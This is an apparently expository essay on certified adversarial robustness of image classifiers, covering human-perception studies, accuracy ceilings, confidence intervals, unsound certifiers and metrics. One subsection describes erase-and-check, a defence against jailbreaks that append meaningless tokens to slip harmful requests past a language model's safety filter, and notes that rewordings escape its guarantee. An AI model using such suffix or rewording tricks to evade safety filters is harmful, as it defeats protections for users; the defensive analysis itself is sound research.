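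A larger sample would not settle the matter either, because the region around an image also contains pictures that no camera took. In MNIST, the smallest distance between images of different digits is 0.737. Half of that is 0.369, so a radius of 0.3 is safe by this measure. Yet people read a different digit in 26% of the images that the team member had altered by hand within 0.3. Those images lie in the gap between the classes, where the dataset is empty but people still recognise digits. Similarly, if we fade a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, viewers must at some point change their answer or see pictures they can't name, and we can't work out where from the distance between the two photographs.

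### What people see within the usual radii

Finding out whether labels change within the usual radii requires showing people the altered photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked a highly robust network with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then classified those 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 counted as invalid.

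Most of the invalid images no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of them, about 280 images or 3% of the test set, most of the human labelers chose the network's label over the original one, so the original label was presumably no longer true. This happened at a perturbation size of 0.031, less than a sixth of the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes.

The evidence is thin, since three colleagues did the labeling and some of the photographs were hard to classify even before the attack. It also doesn't directly show certified mistakes, because the network could not have had a certificate for a correct prediction on any of the 2,629 originals. It misclassified about 630 of them before the attack, and the attack changed its prediction on the rest. But a network with such a certificate for one of the 280 or so originals would give the old label to the attacked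 version, in which people see something else. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. At 2/255 the problem can only be smaller, because each region lies inside the one at 8/255, but they didn't measure by how much.

For full-sized photographs, the Euclidean changes known to alter human perception are much larger than the certified radii. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. When an adversarially trained network guided the alterations, a Euclidean change of 30 shifted about 90% of the answers away from the original category. Changes of this size could also steer people toward a category chosen in advance,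 which they reported 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

A Euclidean change of 30, spread evenly over 150,528 values, is about 20 brightness steps per value. Smoothing typically certifies much smaller radii, around 1. The main risk at small Euclidean radii comes from small objects, because an attacker can concentrate the whole change on the few pixels that matter. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of 19, whereas random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

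### A ceiling from overlapping classes

If regions around inputs of different classes overlap, no classifier can be constant-in-the-ball robust on all of those inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1, class B is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the two classes are equally common. With ε = 0.1, the region around each A input between 0.8 and 1 shares a point with the region around the B input 0.2 above it. The classifier can give that point only one label, so it must fail on at least one input of each pair. The A inputs between 0.8 and 1 make up 10% of the distribution, so robust accuracy can be at most 90%.

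The classifier that switches from A to B at 1 makes no mistakes anywhere in this example, so its exact-in-the-ball robust accuracy is 100%. The ceiling comes from the definition. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also notes that the best classifier can have zero risk under the exact-in-the-ball definition and nonzero risk under the other.

A second kind of overlap also affects ordinary accuracy. A small, blurred photograph might show either a cat or a dog, so even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, combine the two kinds of overlap. They represent the robustness requirement by spreading each input's label evenly over the region around it, which mixes the classes together, and prove that this never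 lowers the Bayes error. They then use the resulting distribution to calculate an upper bound on the certified robust accuracy of any classifier.

They tested the ceiling on Moons, an artificial two-class problem whose distribution is known exactly. The Bayes error was 8.54%, so no classifier could exceed 91.46% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 0.15, the ceiling on certified robust accuracy was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they estimated a ceiling of 67.49%. The best published result they cite, from 2023, was 62.84%, which would leave fewer than five points to gain.

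The CIFAR-10 figure is much less certain than the Moons figure. Nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with a method that replaces each sample image with a small cloud of probability. Such estimates are very rough in 3,072 dimensions, and the clouds can overlap where the images don't. The distances Yang and colleagues measured imply that some classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on the actual CIFAR-10 images at this radius. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators who relabeled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images.

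The network of Bartoldson and colleagues also casts doubt on Zhang and Sun's ceiling. It classified 73.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the radius Zhang and Sun used. The ceiling applies to all classifiers and falls as the radius grows, so both figures can be right only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images. More likely, the estimated ceiling is too low.

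Zhang and Sun also counted an input as robust only if the network correctly labeled the other inputs sampled from its region. This adds the requirement of exact-in-the-ball robustness to the usual one. On CIFAR-10, the certified robust accuracy of their network fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. On Moons, it fell from 84.24% to almost zero, because the two classes overlap so widely that, with enough samples, almost every region contains a point from the other class.

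### Radii that depend on the input

One solution is to give each input its own radius. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class, excluding changes that only make it unrecognisable. For the point (0.6, 0.3), ε*(x) is 0.15. A certificate with a radius below ε*(x) meets both definitions of robustness if the prediction at x is correct. A certificate with a larger radius guarantees that the network misclassifies some input within that radius.

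Calculating ε*(x) requires the true labels of altered inputs, which the classifier is meant to predict. A practical substitute is to measure distances between labeled samples, as *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) does for its robustness tests. The MNIST results show that radii chosen this way can be too large.

Even the correct ε*(x) would not fully solve the problem, because a harmless change to an image can be larger than one that changes its class. A classifier that is robust only up to the size of the change that turns the goldfinch into a pineapple may still fail on slightly larger noise that nobody can see, while one that is robust at a larger radius must call the pineapple a goldfinch. A distance measure that always put changes of class farther away than harmless changes would avoid both errors, but Tramèr and colleagues prove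 that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

Training can reduce the problem without a new distance measure. Networks whose training also included rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often on the altered images. Even so, the networks trained for robustness at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Certificates for sets of labels

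Some images have more than one valid label, and a certificate that requires the classifier to separate those labels is too strict. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) give the example of EuroSAT in *Relaxing Local Robustness*. EuroSAT is a collection of satellite images with ten classes, including highway, river and pasture. Each image has one official label, but many show a road that crosses a river or runs through fields. If an image shows both a highway and a river, an attacker who switches the answer from "highway" to "river" does little harm.

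Their solution is to certify a set of labels. Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest scores. A classifier has relaxed top-K robustness at x if, for some k up to K, this set stays the same throughout the region. Suppose the scores for an image are 5.0 for highway, 4.8 for river and 1.0 for forest, and no difference between two scores can change by more than 1 within the region. The top class might switch, so an ordinary certificate is impossible, but highway and river will remain the top two. The definition lets k vary between images because requiring the top two to stay fixed for every image would exclude some that are robust in the ordinary sense. With scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9 and the same bound, for example, the top class cannot change, but the second and third might swap.

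Leino and Fredrikson certify the property by bounding how much the difference between any two class scores can change per unit of distance. If every class in the set outscores every class outside it by more than this bound times ε, the set cannot change within distance ε. The check doesn't use the true label, so it also works on new inputs.

They also define affinity robustness, a stricter version in which the engineer lists in advance which classes may appear together. The results at a Euclidean radius of 0.141 were as follows, where a certified set counts as right if it contains the official label:

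| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified and right | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Ordinary | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Top 3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | Highway and river may join any class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top 5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes from one family | 32.3% | 59.9% |

Part of the gain is automatic, because a set of three labels is more likely than a single label to include the official one. But the sets also often grouped related classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 families, and 78% of the certified sets from the top-5 network fell within one family, although its training didn't use the families. On EuroSAT, the ordinary network could not certify 39% of the highway images, and the top-3 network certified 72% of those.

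These certificates let the classifier avoid choosing between labels that both fit. They don't help when the region contains an image whose true label is outside the certified set. If a small change turns a highway image into one that shows only forest, the classifier will still certify "highway or river" for it.

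## Certified robust accuracy as an estimate from a sample

The percentages quoted so far describe test sets. Someone deploying a classifier wants to know about inputs that nobody has collected yet, and for those a test-set percentage is only an estimate. To use it, we need to know what quantity it estimates and how far off it may be.

### Population robust accuracy

Let (X, Y) be an input and its true label, drawn from the input distribution. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define the robust accuracy of a classifier F at radius ε as a probability:

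A = P(F(X) = Y, and F is locally robust at X within ε).

This is population robust accuracy, the chance that F classifies a fresh input correctly and robustly. Some papers call it astuteness. It uses constant-in-the-ball robustness, so it ignores changes in the true label inside the region.

Nobody can calculate A for a real image classifier, because the distribution of photographs is unknown and verifiers leave some inputs undecided. For each test input, an evaluator can observe only whether the classifier is right and whether the verifier certifies the input. Let C be the probability that both happen on a fresh input. A sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, so C can't exceed A.

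*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives certified robust accuracy as an average over k test inputs, where an input scores 1 if its prediction is right and certified, and 0 otherwise. If the test inputs are independent draws from the input distribution, each score has an expected value of C, and so does the average. The reported percentage is therefore a sample mean that estimates C, which is a lower bound on A.

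Brau and colleagues call the test-set percentage a lower bound on robust accuracy. This is slightly too strong, because if A and C are both 60%, about half of all possible test sets will give a figure above 60%. A lower bound that holds with a stated confidence has to account for sampling error.

### Intervals for 500 and 10,000 images

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that a smoothed ImageNet classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. They estimated this from a subsample of 500 photographs because certifying each one took 110 seconds. Certifying the standard evaluation set of 50,000 would have taken one graphics processor about two months.

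A result of 49% on 500 images means 245 successes. If the images are independent draws, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the standard Clopper-Pearson interval gives the values of C compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 44.5% to 53.5%. The probability of 245 or more successes is 2.5% if C is at the lower end, and the probability of 245 or fewer is 2.5% if C is at the upper end. Cohen and colleagues use the lower end of this kind of interval to compute each certificate, with noisy copies of one image in place of different images.

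A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. For an observed share p and n images, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.49 and n = 500, the interval is 49% plus or minus 4.4 points. With n = 10,000 and the same p, the margin is 1.0 point. Twenty times as many images make the interval only about 4.5 times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of n. The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper use the full test set of 10,000 images, so they are much more precise than the ImageNet results.

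When two classifiers are tested on the same images, comparing their separate intervals is too cautious, because both tend to succeed on many of the same images. The comparison should instead use the number of images on which only one of them succeeds. Suppose that, out of 500 images, only the first classifier succeeds on 30 and only the second succeeds on 20. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, so we can't tell from this test which classifier is better.

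Each of these intervals is for one radius chosen in advance. Papers often plot certified robust accuracy against many radii, and an interval that covers the whole curve at once has to be wider.

### Proportions and individual inputs

The interval estimates the proportion of fresh draws on which the classifier succeeds, but it doesn't identify those draws. Two classifiers could both score 49% without succeeding on any of the same images.

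The draws also have to be random and independent. If certified robust accuracy is 49%, just over half of all photographs are misclassified or lack a certificate, and an attacker who can choose the starting photograph will choose one of those. Even without an attacker, draws can be dependent. For example, 500 consecutive frames from one video camera show nearly the same scene, so they carry much less information than 500 separate photographs, and the binomial formula would give far too narrow an interval.

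The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own 500 images and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain C. No calculation on a single sample can show whether its interval contains C.

### Undecided inputs

Certified robust accuracy counts an undecided input as a failure. This makes the estimate conservative, but C may be well below A. For the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 verification competition, the share of robust test images was between 66.04% and 72.62%. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to about 65.1% to 73.5%. The undecided images account for 6.6 points of the width and sampling error for only 1.8.

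A larger test set reduces only the sampling error. Reducing the rest of the error takes a better verifier or more computing time, and Kaulen and colleagues note that hard cases often can't be resolved within a reasonable compute budget. When the verifier can neither prove nor refute robustness, an attack can provide an upper limit on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under attack is always at least as high as certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy on a given test set lies between the two.

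### False certificates from smoothing

Cohen and colleagues allowed each smoothing certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being false (α below). The expected number of false certificates is therefore at most 0.5 among 500 images and at most 10 among 10,000.

The effect on an estimate of A is tiny. Suppose the classifier is wrong on an image or isn't robust there. The certification procedure reports a success on that image with probability at most α, so it reports a failure with probability at least 1 − α. Reported failures therefore make up at least (1 − A)(1 − α) of all draws. Dividing by 1 − α gives

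1 − A ≤ (probability of a reported failure)/(1 − α).

At the lower end of the interval above, the reported failure rate is 55.5%. Dividing by 0.999 raises it to 55.6%, so the lower bound on A falls from 44.5% to 44.4%.

Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for a different quantity, the share of these particular test images on which the smoothed classifier is truly right and robust. If the procedure reports success on a share s of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, the true share is at least

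(1/(1 − α)) · (s − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

For s = 0.49, m = 500 and both α and ρ at 0.1%, this comes to 48.0%, a correction of one percentage point. The sampling margin is more than four points. When Cohen and colleagues plotted corrected and uncorrected accuracies for 500 ImageNet photographs, the two lines almost overlapped, so they reported the uncorrected figures.

Some users may need every certificate in a batch to be valid at once. The probability that at least one certificate is invalid is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being invalid (the union bound). With 500 images, setting α to 0.0002% instead of 0.1% ensures that all the certificates are valid with probability at least 99.9%. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, this change reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

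### Unsound certifiers

The argument assumes that C is no larger than A, which holds only if the verifier is sound. If the verifier is unsound, the reported percentage can be far too high, and collecting more test images reduces the sampling error without correcting the overestimate.

Mangal and colleagues found such a failure in cascaded ensembles, which query several certified networks in a fixed order. The cascade returns the prediction and certificate of the first network that can certify its own prediction at the input. If none can, it returns the last network's prediction without a certificate.

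Suppose that network 1 can't certify its prediction at an image x, but network 2 certifies "cat". The cascade returns "cat" as certified. At another image x′, within the certified distance of x, network 1 certifies "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". Both certificates are valid, since network 2 predicts "cat" throughout the region around x and network 1 predicts "dog" throughout the region around x′. But the cascade used a different network for each image, which neither certificate rules out.

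Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for such switches and ran it on cascades that other researchers had trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, a cascade with a claimed certified robust accuracy of 97% classified only 11% of the test set correctly under attack. In almost all the experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was below the certified robust accuracy of its best single member. Mangal and colleagues propose replacing cascades with weighted voting, and they prove that their certification rule for it is sound.

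A system that chooses between models can also be sound if it certifies the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to pick a noise level for each image and another to classify the image with that noise. It certifies a radius within which the noise level stays the same and another within which the label stays the same, and reports the smaller. By the union bound, the probability that either certificate fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so each is allowed α/2.

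Errors in the software can be just as serious. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released with their globally robust networks. Like the certificates for sets of labels, it relies on a Lipschitz constant, L, which bounds how much the difference between two class scores can change per unit of distance. If L is too small, the certifier produces false certificates.

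The software computed L wrongly for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this error by training an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halving the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubling those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before, but the certifier now reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the certifier had certified as robust. At most 13.2% of the images were therefore robust, whereas the usual 95% interval around 98.42% runs from about 98.2% to 98.7%.

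They also found that the certifier approved any output in which all the class scores were equal, at any radius. An attacker who knows the network can search for inputs that produce such an output. Rounding errors could also make L come out as zero when the weights were extremely small. The certifier also estimates L by power iteration, which approximates the true value but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

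Tobler and colleagues had to manipulate their network to get the false 98.42%, so the result doesn't imply that earlier figures from this certifier are badly wrong. The result matters most to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the certifier to check it. Tobler and colleagues also wrote a replacement certifier that uses exact fractions, and they give a machine-checked proof that its code is sound, although the proof doesn't cover some remaining rounding issues.

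Shortcuts can also make certificates unsound. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the radius that smoothing would certify, which avoids running the classifier on most of the noisy copies. At radii of 0.25 and above, the predictions were too large for 19% to 23% of test examples, depending on the model and noise level. A predicted radius may be a useful estimate, but the 0.1% limit on false certificates doesn't apply to it.

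An evaluator can test for unsoundness by attacking certified inputs. If the method allows no failures, one adversarial example inside a certified region shows that it is unsound. With smoothing, a few false certificates are expected, so the evaluator has to check whether there are more than the failure probability α allows.

### Reuse of the test set

The interval is also valid only if nobody chose the classifier because it did well on the test images. Developers usually train many versions of a network, and if they pick the one with the highest test score, part of its lead is due to chance.

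Suppose 250 versions all have a true C of 60%, and their test scores vary independently. The best score will on average be about 1.4 points too high on 10,000 images and about 6 points too high on 500. The real effect is smaller because versions of one network tend to succeed on the same images, which makes their scores correlated.

The number 250 is realistic. Kaulen and colleagues describe CTBench, a benchmark of training methods whose search for good settings took up to 250 evaluations. They also found that most papers on certified training don't disclose how the settings were tuned or what the tuning optimized, so readers can't tell whether the test images influenced the choice of settings.

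If the list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees a score, the union bound provides a correction. With 250 candidates, each interval needs 99.98% confidence for all of them to hold with 95% confidence. On 10,000 images, this increases the margin of error from 1.0 to 1.8 points. CIFAR-10 has no such fixed list, because researchers have used the same 10,000 test images for years and each new method builds on earlier ones that scored well. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the classifier on one set of images and certifying it on others that were not used to choose it.

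A mild form of selection is common in work on smoothing. Cohen and colleagues report the best result at each radius over several noise levels, such as 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25 and 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5. With only a few noise levels to choose from, luck can raise these figures only slightly. But the two figures belong to different classifiers, and the one with σ = 0.25 can't certify any input at radius 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify is about 0.95.

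### Weak classes

An average over all inputs can hide a class with zero certified robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so a certified robust accuracy of 60% could mean 60% in every class, or 66.7% in nine classes and zero in the tenth. If the tenth class is the one that matters in use, the average doesn't show whether the classifier is robust on it.

Smoothing can produce this pattern. The vote at an image depends on where its noisy copies land. If a class occupies only a narrow region of the input space, most copies land outside it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses cone-shaped regions and shows that as the noise increases, a point's certified radius grows, then shrinks, and finally drops to zero. The radius reaches zero at lower noise levels for narrower cones. More noise can therefore raise the certified radii of broad classes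 while reducing those of narrow classes to zero.

Estimating accuracy per class takes far more data. With 1,000 images per class, the margin around 60% is about 3 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 500 photographs contains at most one image from most classes and gives almost no information about any single class. Even the full set of 50,000 has only 50 photographs per class, which gives a margin of about 14 points around 50%. The class with the lowest score out of 1,000 probably also had bad luck in the sample, so its score tends to underestimate its true accuracy.

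### When no failures occur

Suppose a classifier succeeds on every one of n test inputs. Its true failure rate q needn't be zero. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 3 failures in 10,000. One failure raises it to about 4.7 in 10,000. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would require testing about 3 million independent inputs without a failure. At the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, certifying that many would take one graphics processor about 17 months. Someone would also have to collect and label 3 million images that weren't used to develop the classifier.

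The same formula gives the cap of about 3.8σ on smoothing radii. When all n noisy copies of an image get the same label, Cohen and colleagues can conclude only that the top class has probability at least α^(1/n).

Certificates don't tighten the bound, because each one counts as a single success among the test inputs, even though it covers infinitely many altered versions of an image. The number of independent inputs limits how tight the bound can be, however large the certified regions are.

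No current image classifier comes near a perfect score on a large photographic test set, so the zero-failure case mainly shows the most that testing could establish. It is more relevant to narrower claims. For example, an evaluator who finds no robustly wrong inputs among 10,000 can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new inputs are robustly wrong.

### Average certified radius

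Papers on smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, the mean over the test set with each misclassified image counted as zero. This equals the area under the curve of certified robust accuracy against radius.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that a useless classifier, one that always predicts the same class, can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Its certified radius on images of that class grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases, while each image of any other class contributes zero to the average.

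The number of copies can also change which classifier ranks higher. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always gives the same answer, so it is right half the time. The other is right on every input, and 90% of its noisy copies agree. Their average certified radii are as follows:

| Noisy copies per input | Always the same answer | Right on every input |
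|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the classifier that ignores its input stays ahead.

The cause is the shape of the smoothing formula. If the share of an image's noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the radius grows from 2.3σ to about 3.1σ. Raising the share from zero to 0.76 on another image adds about as much to the average radius, but also corrects a wrong prediction. A developer can therefore raise the average most effectively by working on images that the classifier already labels reliably.

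Sun and colleagues tested this by training a classifier that deliberately favors easy images. It discards the hard ones partway through training and repeats the easy ones more often. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they compared it with ordinary training on noisy images:

| Training | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
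| Favoring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

The classifier had the highest average certified radius of all the methods tested, but it was wrong or abstained on about 41% of the images, compared with 31% after ordinary training. The gains at larger radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress there. Whether those gains justify the lost accuracy depends on which attacks the user expects, and the average certified radius does not take that into account.

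The choice of metric has affected which methods researchers regard as best. Sun and colleagues reviewed conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised their models and claimed a new best result. Seven of those claims relied only on the average certified radius and did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, or how the top class's share of the vote is distributed across test images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still presents an average certified radius of 2.886 on MNIST as a new best result, alongside certified accuracies.

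### Certified accuracies in 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading approaches to certification for Euclidean distance, randomized smoothing and networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant. A network with such a limit certifies an input in a single run, because the top class's lead over the other classes and the known limit determine the radius. The certificate uses no random noise, so it has no failure probability.

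The highest figures for such networks come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*:

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures all come from one network, which was trained with extra images from a diffusion model. The ImageNet figures come from two networks, one trained for each radius.

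The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points for the 81.7% measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and about 0.4 points for the 41.2% measured on ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images. At these sample sizes, sampling error is a minor concern, and the size of the certified radius matters more. A Euclidean distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. Even at this small radius, more than 18% of the images were misclassified or had no certificate.

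Smoothing does better than Lipschitz networks at large radii on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists certified accuracies of 45.0% at radius 1 and 28.0% at radius 2 for a 2019 smoothing method that adds adversarial training. The figure at radius 1 is about twice the best Lipschitz network's 22.4%, though each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false. According to the paper, methods that clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model still lead on ImageNet but require more computation.

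The ranking also depends on the distance measure. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 under the largest-change measure at radius 8/255. Percentages for different measures or radii can't be ranked together, because each estimates a different probability.

### A filter for harmful prompts

The same statistics apply to text. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, screens prompts for a language model. Language models read text as word fragments called tokens, and attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens to the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter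 flags any of these versions.

If the filter flags the plain request, erase-and-check also rejects the prompt after an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the plain request. One run of the filter on the plain request can therefore certify it against every ending of up to d tokens. The certified rate on a sample of harmful requests is the share the filter detects without an attack. If it detects 460 out of 500, the certified rate is 92%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to 94%.

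Raising d from 20 to 200 leaves this rate unchanged, even though the certificates then cover far more altered prompts, but it increases the number of harmless prompts that the method rejects. With d = 20, the filter examines 21 versions of each prompt. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, erase-and-check may reject up to 21% of harmless prompts. A filter that flags everything would have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that the method accepts.

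The proof covers only added endings. If an attacker rewords the request, the result is a new input, and the filter may miss it. The 92% applies to rewordings only if they appeared in the sample of 500 about as often as attackers use them.

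## How far certificates reach beyond the sampled inputs

If the certified regions around the sampled inputs together covered most of the inputs a classifier will receive, we would already know its predictions on those inputs.

### The volume of a certified region

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the set of all possible images is a cube with 784 dimensions and a volume of 1. A certificate of radius 0.1 in the largest-change measure lets each pixel move by 0.1 in either direction, which is at most a fifth of its range. The region's share of the cube is therefore at most

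0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

The true share is even smaller, because a digit's black background pixels can only get brighter. Certificates for all 60,000 training images would cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the cube. For one CIFAR-10 image at radius 8/255, the share is at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴.

Almost any region looks negligible by this standard. A box that spans 99% of every pixel's range fills less than 0.04% of the cube, and a box must span 99.9% of every range to fill half of it.

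Volume is also the wrong measure because it weights all points of the cube equally, and the input distribution does not. A point drawn uniformly from the cube looks like television static, which a digit classifier won't encounter in use. Suppose that every handwritten digit lay within 0.1 of one of 100 templates. Then 100 certificates of radius 0.1, centered at the templates, would cover every input the classifier could meet while filling at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁶ of the cube. Conversely, a region could fill nearly the whole cube and contain no digits.

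### The probability that a fresh input is covered

The probability that a fresh input lands in at least one certified region is the important quantity here, and we can call it the coverage of the certificates. An evaluator can estimate coverage without labels by collecting fresh inputs, finding the certified samples near each one, and calculating the fraction of fresh inputs that lie within a sample's certified radius.

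If a new input lies at distance d from a sample with certified radius R, and d is less than R, the network must give both the same prediction. The prediction is also constant within R − d of the new input, because every point in that smaller region is also within R of the sample. For an input near the edge of the sample's region, the certificate therefore fixes the prediction but guarantees almost no robustness around it. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct only if it was correct for the sample and the two inputs have the same true label.

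### Distances between images of the same digit

On MNIST, regions of the usual radii around the training images contain none of the test images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports this result and also measures the distance between every two images of the same digit. For each digit, even the closest two were much more than 0.05 apart, measured by the largest change in any pixel, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the MNIST problems of the 2021 verification competition. A follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports that regions of radius 0.2 also contain no test images.

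One example in the follow-up shows why better verifiers would not help. A certain handwritten 1 is 0.53 away from the closest of about 6,000 training images of that digit. But an adversarial example exists only 0.2 away, so no sound verifier can certify a radius around the image that comes close to reaching its nearest neighbor.

The largest-change measure makes neighbors look particularly distant because it counts only the pixel that differs most. If one writer's stroke is a pixel wider than another's, a background pixel in one image is an ink pixel in the other, and the distance is close to 1. Euclidean distance combines the differences across all pixels, but Geng and colleagues found that the radii verifiers can prove are also much smaller than the Euclidean distances between real images.

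Collecting more samples reduces the distance to the nearest one only slowly. If images vary in k independent ways, halving the typical distance requires about 2ᵏ times as many samples. If handwritten 1s varied in only ten independent ways, reducing the distance from 0.53 to 0.05 would require about 18 billion times as many images.

### Regions defined by the network's own units

Because balls around images are too small, Geng and colleagues proposed regions defined by activation patterns instead. An activation pattern is a list of ReLU units with a required state, on or off, for each. Images of the same digit tend to switch many of the same units on and off, even when their pixels differ widely. To build a pattern for the digit 1, the team recorded which units were on for each training image of a 1. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern lists a unit as "on" if it was on for at least 99% of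 those images, and as "off" if it was on for at most 1%. It omits all other units. The pattern's region consists of every input, anywhere in the cube, that puts all the listed units in their required states.

A verifier can check such a region much as it checks a ball, but more easily, because the listed units can't switch. For a network with four layers of 256 units, the verifier proved that every input that follows the 99% pattern for 1 gets the label "1". Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 follow the pattern, so the proof covers 84% of them, with a margin of error of about two points.

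That figure is for one digit. Adding up the counts for all ten digits gives the following results on the 10,000 test images:

| Threshold | Follow their own digit's pattern | Follow another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 images |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 images |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 image |
| 90% | 7.8% | none |

Lowering the threshold adds units to each digit's pattern, so fewer images follow it. At a threshold of 100%, the regions overlap, and the team could construct inputs that followed the patterns of any two digits at once. They proved that no input can follow two patterns at 99%.

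Coverage figures for patterns need more care than coverage figures for balls. The set of all inputs that the network labels "1" has a constant prediction by definition, and it contains every 1 that the network classifies correctly. Establishing this needs no verifier, and it doesn't show that the inputs in the set are really 1s. A pattern is more informative than the network's label only if it leaves out inputs that the network wrongly labels "1".

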